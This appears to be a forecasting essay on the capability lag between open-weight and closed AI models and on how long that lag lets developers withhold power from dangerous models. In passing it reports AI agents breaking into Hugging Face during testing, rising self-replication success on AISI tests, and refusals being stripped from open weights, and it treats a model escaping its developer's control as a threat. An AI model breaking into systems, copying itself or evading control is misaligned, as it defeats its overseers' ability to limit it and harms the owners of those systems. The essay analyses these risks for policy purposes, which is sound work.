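The early lag estimates were probably too high. On the same index, yaroslavvb found a lag of 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A line through those two points falls by 0.36 months per month and reaches zero in spring 2027. But the index's tests are so hard for older models that their scores mean little, and on the ECI, DeepSeek-V3's lag is only 3.5 months. If the line starts from that figure instead, it is almost flat and reaches zero in about 50 years. Dborin's line used more points, but the early ones have the same weakness.

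The index also gives a lot of weight to programming, where open-weight models had improved most. By Dborin's count, the lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most other benchmarks it grew moderately. The coding lag had little room left to fall, so much of the decline behind the forecast could not continue. Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, suspected that the index did not represent the true frontier. He expected open-weight models to stay close in coding because so much code is public and software can check the answers.

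Coding counts for much less in the average over 18 benchmarks. If the coding index is one of the 18, a fall of 13.5 months there lowers the average by only 0.75 months, and a rise of about 0.8 months in each of the other 17 would cancel it. The average can therefore stay flat when one benchmark changes a lot and many others change slightly in the opposite direction.

The forecast looked good until late October, when Artificial Analysis changed the index's tests and the score gap widened from 3 points to 12. Anyone who bets on a forecast like this should agree beforehand which version of the index will settle the bet.

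Finally, a straight-line forecast assumes that closing the gap completely is no harder than narrowing it. A follower can narrow the gap by copying methods that already work, but to catch up and stay level, it has to find new methods as quickly as the leaders do.

### The trend depends on the measure

Other estimates do not agree on whether the lag is growing or shrinking:

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag | Change |
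|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, ECI averages | 3 months (2023 to October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) | Slightly longer |
| 17-benchmark analysis | About 4 months (January 2025) | 4 to 6 months on public tests, 8 to 10 on private ones (2026) | Longer |
| Dborin, 18 benchmarks | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months (June 2026) | None |
| AISI, hacking | 6 to 10 months (models from January to September 2025) | 4 to 7 months (models from April and June 2026) | Shorter |
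| CAISI, broad capability | 8 months (April 2026) | 6 months (June 2026) | Shorter |
| Raschka, lag at release | 130 days (January 2025) | 64 days (November 2026) | Shorter |

Much of the disagreement comes from starting several of these comparisons at DeepSeek-R1. R1 trailed the closed frontier at release by 34 days on the ECI but 130 on the Progress Index, so the lag has grown since then on the ECI and shrunk on the Progress Index.

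The forecast also depends on the period used. On the ECI, the lag rose from 100 days in July 2025 to 285 in late January 2026, then fell to 153 by 20 April. Extrapolating from the first six months would show open-weight models falling ever further behind, while extrapolating from the next three would show them reaching parity by August.

The hacking lag may also have stopped falling. In October, Barry estimated it at six to seven months, or about four to six if counted to the release of GLM-5.3, which is no shorter than AISI's July result. These figures fit a lag that has moved up and down for two years without a clear trend.

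### Mozilla's fit to task lengths

In September, Mozilla published a fit to METR's task-length data that implies a much faster change. The length of task that a model can complete half the time doubles every 5.5 months for closed models and every 3.9 months for open-weight models, which are 4.4 months behind.

In one month, open-weight models gain 1/3.9 of a doubling. Closed models need 5.5/3.9, or 1.41, months to gain the same amount. Open-weight models therefore cover 1.41 months' worth of closed progress every month, and the lag shrinks by the extra 0.41 months. After t months it is

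4.4 − 0.41t

which reaches zero after 10.7 months, in late July 2027 if we start counting on 1 September 2026.

The result depends heavily on the doubling times. scaling01 estimates that the doubling time for leading models is about four months, not 5.5. If we keep Mozilla's doubling time for open-weight models and its estimate that closed models handle tasks 1.74 times as long, the lag is 3.2 months and shrinks by only 0.026 months per month, which puts parity more than ten years away.

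Mozilla's doubling time for closed models may be too long because METR's tests have a ceiling. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) added that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. If the tasks are too easy for the best closed models, their progress will appear to slow, and open-weight models will appear to catch up.

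The line for open-weight models rests on even less data. METR's log of updates up to May 2026 lists DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3, some Qwen models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking. The most recent of these, Kimi K2 Thinking, dates from November 2025, ten months before Mozilla published its fit. Mozilla cites version 1.1 of the data, and in April the forum user louismegatron found no Chinese models in that version. Mozilla calls its calculation a simplified reproduction.

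METR's few results also don't show the lag shrinking. In a preliminary evaluation of six DeepSeek and Qwen models, METR found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024, a lag of roughly six to eight months. In November 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking could handle tasks of about an hour, similar to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier. These figures suggest that the lag stayed level or grew, whereas Mozilla's formula, extrapolated backwards, has it shrinking from about ten months in mid-2025 to 8.5 in November. The formula matches METR's later result but not the earlier one.

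Newer evidence has to come from other tests, and some of it, like Mozilla's fit, suggests that the lag is shrinking. By Raschka's count, the lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 in late July to 64 for K3.1 Pro in early November, a decline of about 0.3 months per month. But this comparison covers two releases from one company, and Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind on the same index in 2024.

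louismegatron also argued that Chinese models could match the leaders on METR's tasks, and still cost less, by trying each task twice. A model that succeeds with probability p succeeds at least once in n independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, so two attempts would turn 50% into 75%. The attempts are not independent, though. On tasks near the limit of GPT-5's ability, METR found that the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A second attempt helps only with the mixed third. If the model solves those half the time, its overall success rate rises from 50% to about 58%.

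### What could change the lag

Epoch AI finds that the closed frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that pace, an eight-point gap is a lag of about seven months, in the middle of the six to eight months that the broad tests suggest for early 2026. Without a major change, seven months is also a sensible forecast for the end of 2027, give or take a few months depending on how recent the latest strong open-weight model is. On Raschka's count, where open-weight models look better, the equivalent figure is about three months.

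Four events could move the lag away from seven months. The sizes below are rough, and each assumes that nothing else changes:

| Event | Lag after a year | Sign to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies stop publishing their flagships | About 10 months | A flagship goes on sale with no date for its weights |
| Closed companies hold back their best models for an extra three and a half months | About 3.5 months behind public models, at least 7 behind internal ones | Longer delays between a model's first internal use and its public release |
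| AI-run research speeds up the closed companies alone | 8 to 9.5 months, and still growing | The score gap grows on an unchanged index before the lag does |
| The Chinese companies' compute disadvantage halves | About 5 months | Chinese training runs get closer in size to American ones |

If Chinese developers stopped releasing the weights of their flagship models, K3.1 Pro would still be available, so the lag would grow by one day each day until another open-weight model surpassed it. By Raschka's count, closed models reached K3.1 Pro's level on 1 September 2026. If American open-weight models stay 175 days behind closed ones, as Amazon's Ergo was at release, one should reach that level in late February 2027. The lag would then settle at nearly three months more than it is now.

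There is little sign so far that open-weight releases will stop completely, even since China proposed its export rules. Longer delays before release are more likely, and a ten-week wait like Meta's would add about two months to Moonshot's lag.

**Closed companies hold back their best models.** This makes open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the public got Fable 5. If every closed flagship reached the public that much later than it does now, open-weight models would trail publicly released closed models by three and a half months instead of seven, without any improvement of their own. The lag behind internal models would stay the same or grow, since followers could not distill a model they had no access to.

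scaling01 thought in July that this explained Kimi K3's apparent success. He expected talk of catching up to end once Anthropic and OpenAI released Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, which he presumed had finished training. That turned out to be at least partly wrong. Fable 5.1 came out, and K3.1 Pro matched it on the Progress Index 64 days later. By December, however, Fable 5.2 was 31 points ahead of K3.1 Pro.

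**AI-run research speeds up the leaders.** The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which a team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. It concludes that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers.

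If the closed frontier starts gaining 28 points a year while open-weight models continue at 14, the score gap starts growing immediately, from 8 points to 22 after a year. The time lag does not change for the first seven months, because open-weight models are still passing levels that closed models reached at the old pace. After that, open-weight models need a month to cover what closed models covered in half a month, so the lag grows by half a month every month. After a year, the lag is about 9.4 months, or 8.3 if closed models improve only 1.4 times as fast as before.

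By METR's account, Anthropic's progress sped up around October 2025. If open-weight developers had kept to their old pace, the lag should have started growing around May 2026. On Raschka's count, the lag fell between July and November. Open-weight developers may have sped up too, since they can use most of the same models for research and copy from them. It may also be that much of the acceleration has not reached the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that public models alone could be read as showing steady progress with one jump, at Mythos. The acceleration is clear only when the data include internal models.

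The calculation could also be much too mild, because it assumes a single increase in speed. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the study, estimates that researchers must become roughly ten times as productive to double the pace of progress, because computing power for experiments also limits progress. Anthropic's staff informally report being about 12 times as productive. If better models keep raising that figure, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In that case, a lag of a few months could mean an enormous difference in capability.

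**Compute limits ease.** If compute explains the whole score gap, halving the closed companies' tenfold compute advantage would shorten the lag by about two months. The true effect is probably smaller, because compute is unlikely to explain the whole gap and developers need time to turn new chips into new models. Epoch doesn't expect the compute gap to narrow much soon, so this is the least likely of the four events to matter by the end of 2027.

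Two of the events may well happen together. A closed company that gets large research gains from its strongest model has a reason not to release it. The public lag could then stay short or even shrink while the lag behind internal models grows, which a forecast based only on public scores would miss.

### Who expects the lag to grow, hold or shrink

In his mid-2026 predictions for Interconnects, Lambert expects the lag to grow, with American closed developers clearly drawing ahead, partly because he foresees funding trouble for Chinese companies. Closed companies can also train on feedback from people who use tools such as Claude Code and Codex at work, which he calls the first clear technical area in which they can dominate.

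But he also thinks that open-weight developers will keep pace on well-established benchmarks and fall further behind in work that is harder to measure, such as helping an office worker whose problems change every day. Every index in this section could stay flat even if he is right about both, so the forecast is hard to disprove. The funding prediction is easier to check, because weaker or less frequent Chinese releases during 2027 would support it.

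Epoch AI expects something closer to the present lag, because copying has so far offset the closed companies' advantage in compute. scaling01 also expects Chinese models to stay behind. He fitted separate trend lines to the best Chinese and American models, and the two lines never cross on the ECI. His trends for individual companies explain why. Moonshot was gaining 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic. Without his estimate for Mythos Preview, Anthropic's rate falls to 18.1, which is still the fastest of the four.

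The same method, applied to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, predicts that Chinese models will pass American ones in late 2027, and that Moonshot will pass Anthropic as early as February. scaling01 doesn't believe this, because he thinks the index measures everyday usefulness rather than general capability. Dborin's experience extrapolating the same index is another reason for doubt.

SemiAnalysis expects open-weight developers to catch up faster. If catch-up time halved again, they would match the first model of the next era in about two and a half to three months. But the earlier halving depends on which models are compared.

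The lag in SemiAnalysis's figures can also be measured in leading closed releases, and by that measure it grew. In the reasoning era, open-weight models took 8.5 months to catch up and closed releases came an average of 120 days apart, so the lag was about 2.2 releases. In the agentic era, catching up took only 4.8 months, but the average interval fell to 51 days, so the lag was about 2.9 releases.

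Some forecasts made right after Kimi K3's announcement were bolder. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) reported that analysts thought K3 could narrow the gap with the United States to "weeks". K3 turned out to be 95 days behind on the Progress Index and more than four months behind on scaling01's preliminary ECI estimate.

The next forecast to check is scaling01's date for Chinese models to match Mythos Preview, which he estimates at 161 on the ECI. His central date is 7 March 2027, 11 months after Anthropic announced the model, with a 90% range from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. These dates may be too late, because K3.1 Pro had already passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index when its weights came out in November, seven months after the Mythos announcement, and scaling01 puts Fable 5 at 160, one point below Mythos Preview. If a Chinese open-weight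 model scores 161 on the ECI before 28 December, it will have matched Mythos Preview before his range begins.

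## Using the lag to judge how long power can be withheld from a capable model

If the lag stays at about seven months, closed companies alone will control each new level of capability for about seven months after they release it. How much safety this provides depends on whether a dangerous situation begins as soon as a model is capable enough to do serious harm, or only when somebody gives the model enough power to do it.

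### Capability and power

A model's capability is what it could do if it had the means, and its power is what it can do with the tools, accounts, money, computers and autonomy people have given it. The same model can have different amounts of power depending on who is using it. For example, Anthropic's public Fable 5 passes questions about hacking to the weaker Opus 4.8, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), while the restricted version, Mythos 5, lacks some of those safeguards.

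If a model's danger depends on how much power it is given, a developer can build a very capable model and extend its power slowly. A bank might let the model draft payments, then let it make small ones under supervision, and raise the limit only after months without a serious mistake. Going slowly in this way doesn't avoid the danger if the danger comes from capability itself, because building the model is already the dangerous step.

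For most uses today, whether a model can do harm seems to depend on the power it has been given. A model can't misdirect a bank's payments if it has no access to the bank's systems. But giving a model tools can also make it more capable. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compared models with and without good scaffolds, the software that lets a model use tools or break a task into parts. In late 2024, the best scaffolds built by outsiders raised success on a set of programming tasks by almost 40%, though the difference has since narrowed. A developer that tests a model with few tools may underestimate what it can do with more.

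A capable model may also obtain power that nobody meant to give it. On AISI's tests of self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers, success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, though AISI had no evidence of models trying this spontaneously. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A developer can extend power to a model slowly only while it can enforce limits on the model itself.

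### How open weights set a time limit

Even a developer that can enforce its limits has no say over other people's models:

1. A closed developer builds a model with a dangerous capability and gives it little power.
2. Months later, somebody publishes the weights of an equally capable model.
3. Everyone who runs those weights decides what to connect them to, and nobody can recall the copies.
4. From then on, the closed developer's caution limits only its own model.

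One developer's restraint can therefore hold back the power of such models for at most

time limit = time held internally + lag after release

The argument assumes that somebody will be reckless or malicious, which is close to certain with many users. If each of 10,000 users has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the model a dangerous amount of power, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. Refusals trained into the weights are little protection because users can remove them. In *a year to fix security*, a blog post from September 2026, the software developer jyn describes a modified version of GLM-5.3-Flash, a cheaper relative of GLM-5.3. The group that modified it reports that it no longer refuses any of the harmful requests in a standard test.

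A developer can't always extend the limit by delaying its model's release. Each extra month of delay adds to the time before release, but if open-weight developers keep the same pace, they will catch up a month sooner after release. The delay helps only if those developers need the released model to catch up, for example by distilling it. Another closed company may also end the period early by giving its own model more power, although governments can at least regulate that company.

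The limit also varies by use, because "equally capable" depends on the task. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* argues that open-weight models keep pace on key benchmarks but can't yet match closed models at working robustly as agents in varied situations. For a danger that requires long independent work, the relevant lag is the one on long tasks.

### Why capabilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

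The time limit would exist even if nobody published weights, but it would be longer. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect lowers the cost of reaching a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. For example, the cost of training a program to recognise objects in photographs with 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The performance effect raises the level each developer can reach on a fixed budget, so the richest developers stay ahead while their earlier capabilities spread.

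A rough calculation gives the limit without open weights. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year. Better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about 2.8-fold a year, on Epoch's central estimate from 2024. Together they make a given capability about four times cheaper each year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget could then match the leader's current model after

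log(10) / log(4) ≈ 1.7 years

or 20 months, without copying anything. Published weights shorten the wait because their users pay only to run the model.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She compares AI with a world in which making a nuclear weapon takes less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the big enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. According to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, controls on nuclear weapons have in reality been costly but somewhat enforceable, because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

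Toner therefore wants governments to use the buffer to make society harder to harm, instead of trying to contain a capability indefinitely. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

Her buffer can be longer than the time limit above, because it starts when experts can clearly foresee a capability, which may be before any model has it. When OpenAI reported that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, she argued that the buffer for that danger had already begun. She supports lengthening the buffer through better forecasting, which would start it earlier, and modest delays to open release, which would end it later.

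### Three lags and one repair job

Whether the time limit is long enough depends on what defenders have to do before it runs out. Anthropic has been using its models to find flaws in open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. By 2 November 2026, it had reported 5,087 flaws, and maintainers had fixed 629 of them, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Suppose the task is to release a fix for all 5,087.

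On 22 May, the dashboard showed 1,596 reported flaws and 97 fixes, according to a message on a security mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026). Maintainers therefore released 532 fixes in 164 days, or just under 100 a month.

Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for three and a half months before the public got Fable 5 on 9 June. If we take that as the time held internally and assume a steady pace of repair since May, the three lags give these results:

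| Lag after release | Total time limit | End of the limit | Fixes released by then | Share of the 5,087 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6.5 months | 9 September 2026 | about 450 | 9% |
| 8 months | 11.5 months | 9 February 2027 | about 950 | 19% |
| 12 months | 15.5 months | 9 June 2027 | about 1,340 | 26% |

The real limit for building exploits was about six months, close to the first row. A 12-month lag would have allowed about three times as many fixes but still left roughly three-quarters of the flaws open. At the recent pace, maintainers would finish the fixes in summer 2030. To finish by June 2027, they would have to work more than six times as fast from November on.

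The table probably makes the situation look somewhat worse than it is. Anthropic may miss fixes that maintainers release without an announcement, and many of the flaws are minor. By late May, maintainers had fixed 14% of the flaws that Anthropic rated high or critical (75 of 530), compared with 6% of all reported flaws. The dashboard now counts flaws found by other Claude models, so its scope may also have broadened since May. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Schneier (2026) found the low number of fixes odd and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without giving details.

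Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes slow patching to a shortage of people. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some open-source maintainers received so many reports that they asked Anthropic to slow down. Companies working on their own code used Claude Opus 4.7 to fix over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 30 times the open-source pace, though those flaws may have been easier to fix.

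Users also have to install a fix once it is released. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains that the company normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, to protect people who update slowly. A three-month lag could end during that time. jyn adds that critical systems often need a technician on site or a carefully staged update, and considers this the hard part.

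### Running large models takes hardware and money

Running thousands of copies of a model takes far more money than downloading it. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A criminal group with $10 million would have about a thousandth of that. Open weights don't enable such a group to create dangers that depend on an enormous number of copies working at once, such as an automated research programme that rivals a leading company's.

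But many attacks need much less. At the advertised price of GLM-5.2, $10 million would pay for more than 200,000 full attempts at the simulated company network that AISI uses in its hacking tests. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has dropped by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. At that rate, what costs $10 million today would cost $1–2 million in a year.

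Someone who wants to avoid renting from a hosting company, which could refuse or report a customer, needs a model that runs at home. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that the best models that could run on a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. A Qwen model with about 30 billion weights scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July 2025, almost eight months after OpenAI's o1 came out and scored 52. Epoch warned that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer.

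That is still Epoch's latest figure for consumer hardware, and the lag may have grown since. In a talk at the AI Engineer (2026) conference, Ahmad Osman predicted that a model as good as GLM-5.2 would run on one such card by late 2027. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which came out in December 2025, so the prediction implies a lag of about two years. Osman calls his prediction conservative. Toner similarly says it often takes a couple of years to go from needing a world-class computing cluster to needing only a gaming chip.

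People with more money don't have to wait that long. jyn estimates that GLM-5.3-Flash runs on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000, and cites a test in which a graphics card costing about $6,000 produced 20 tokens a second. At that speed, one attempt at one of AISI's narrow hacking tasks, which have a limit of 2.5 million tokens, would take up to 35 hours. Nobody had published hacking scores for the Flash version when jyn wrote, so how close it came to the full GLM-5.3 was a guess.

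The need for hardware therefore delays hobbyists further, perhaps by a year or more, but it barely delays a government, a company or a well-funded criminal group.

### Tools, accounts and trust do not come with the weights

Much of the power a closed model could have comes from contracts and reputation, which an equally capable downloaded model would lack. A downloaded model has no bank account or customers, and no hospital has agreed to let it change prescriptions.

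Tools are the easiest of these to replace. Outside developers built the scaffolds in AISI's comparison, and a user can likewise connect an open-weight model to a browser, a command line or an email account.

Accounts are harder to get, but criminals can steal them. Anthropic describes a fraudster who broke into a bank customer's email and made fake phone calls to set up an unauthorized $1.5 million transfer, which Mythos Preview helped the bank stop. A model that is good at hacking or impersonation makes this kind of theft easier.

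Banks, employers and governments each decide how much to trust AI agents. AISI reports that people are increasingly entrusting agents with high-stakes tasks such as transferring assets. Once an equally capable open-weight model exists, a cautious developer can no longer slow this trend by refusing to offer a service, because another company can build it from the open weights.

But the company still needs the agreement of whoever controls the asset. However long the lag is, a central bank can keep all AI models out of its payment system, and an army can keep them out of its weapons. The time limit does not apply to this kind of power as long as the institution's security holds. A policy of extending power slowly should therefore bind the institutions that grant access as well as the developers of models.

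### Defenders hold stronger models throughout

By the time an open-weight model can find a certain kind of flaw, closed models should be better at finding it, and defenders can use them. Pilz and colleagues think the leaders' continuing advantage could protect people, for example by helping defenders find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Toner thinks this can partly work in some cases.

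A better model's advantage shrinks as a skill nears its ceiling, and finding software flaws may be close to that point. The reporters Baptista and Chen cite figures published by Z.ai in which GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws, and Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. In April, the former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos predicted in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* that open-weight models would catch up at finding bugs in "something like six months", and on this test they did so in about four.

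Mythos 5 kept a large lead over GLM-5.3 in turning flaws into working attacks, completing 247 attack-development tasks in six hours compared with 130. This helps defenders, because an attacker with the open-weight model will fail to exploit some of the flaws it finds. Leaders can also run more copies than attackers, which helps even when the models are equally good.

But a stronger model doesn't help users who haven't installed the fix, and attackers can turn published fixes into exploits, as GLM-5.3's results on Firefox showed. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 Firefox fixes into exploits. It did the same with 8 of 21 fixes for the core of Windows, even though Microsoft doesn't publish the source code. An attacker with a weaker model would produce fewer exploits, but may need only one that works.

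Attackers may also adopt new methods faster. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* argues that the central risk is defenders failing to keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automation. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic of open release similarly says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital can't. Open weights can help defenders too. The same article reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July break-in.

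The reply is therefore sound for organisations that have access to the best models and can act on what they find. It is weak for the rest, and weakest in fields that favour the attacker. Pilz and colleagues give an example from biology, where even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

### The first dangerous system would probably be internal

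Pilz and colleagues expect the developers with the most compute to reach new dangerous capabilities first. If one of those capabilities could cause irreversible harm, the first model to have it would probably be running inside a closed company, before any release. The lag wouldn't have started yet, so even a long one wouldn't prevent the harm.

I see no good answer to this, so the time-limit argument should be set aside. Each month that a company keeps a model internal gives software defenders more time to prepare, but if the danger is the model itself, that month adds to the exposure.

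The outcome also depends on how much power the company gives its internal agents. It still decides whether they can reach the internet, start training runs or change their own monitoring, so limits on power matter most in this period.

Companies have begun to treat internal use as a separate risk. The LessWrong post *I suspect OpenAI and Google would have been responsible if they’d developed Mythos* argues that internal deployments are increasingly important, and notes that Anthropic was worried enough about Mythos to introduce a new testing window. The break-in at Hugging Face began with a closed company's own test.

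The lag matters again if the first company recognises the danger and shelves its model. Pilz and colleagues point out that falling costs would still let more people build such a model, which raises the risk that somebody eventually does. The lag is then a rough guide to how long everyone else has to find a way to control such a model. A short lag may also tempt the first company to give its internal models more power sooner, to stay ahead.

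Toner excludes this danger from her argument. She writes that people have long experience of adapting to criminals' use of new tools but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves, and she is much less confident that adaptation would work in that case.

### Relative and absolute dangers

Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier, wherever it is, from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Similarly, some dangers depend on how the attacker's model compares with the defender's, while others begin once a model that anyone can run passes a fixed threshold.

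| Danger | What it depends on | Is a constant lag reassuring? |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoing rivals in automated trading | Relative capability | Yes, for whoever has the better model |
| Attacks on software whose owners find and fix flaws quickly | Mostly relative capability | Largely, if the owners can use the best models |
| Attacks on systems that nobody updates | A fixed threshold | No |
| Helping a novice to make a known virus | A fixed threshold | No |
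| A model that escapes its developer's control | A fixed threshold, probably reached first inside a closed company | No |

If the lag stays constant, open-weight models will pass every threshold that closed models pass, only later. Closed models will have advanced further by then, but that does not make the open-weight models less dangerous.

Biology shows why the threshold matters. AISI found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts using only the internet. Writing a procedure is much easier than carrying it out. But if a later open-weight model helped people do both, a better closed model would not make the virus less infectious. Protection would have to come from measures such as screening synthetic DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and preparing vaccines, all of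 which Toner suggests doing during the buffer.

If the pace of AI progress doubles and the lag stays at seven months, closed models' lead in points also doubles, which helps defenders who use them. But everyone else still has only seven months to prepare for each new danger, and twice as many may arrive in that time.
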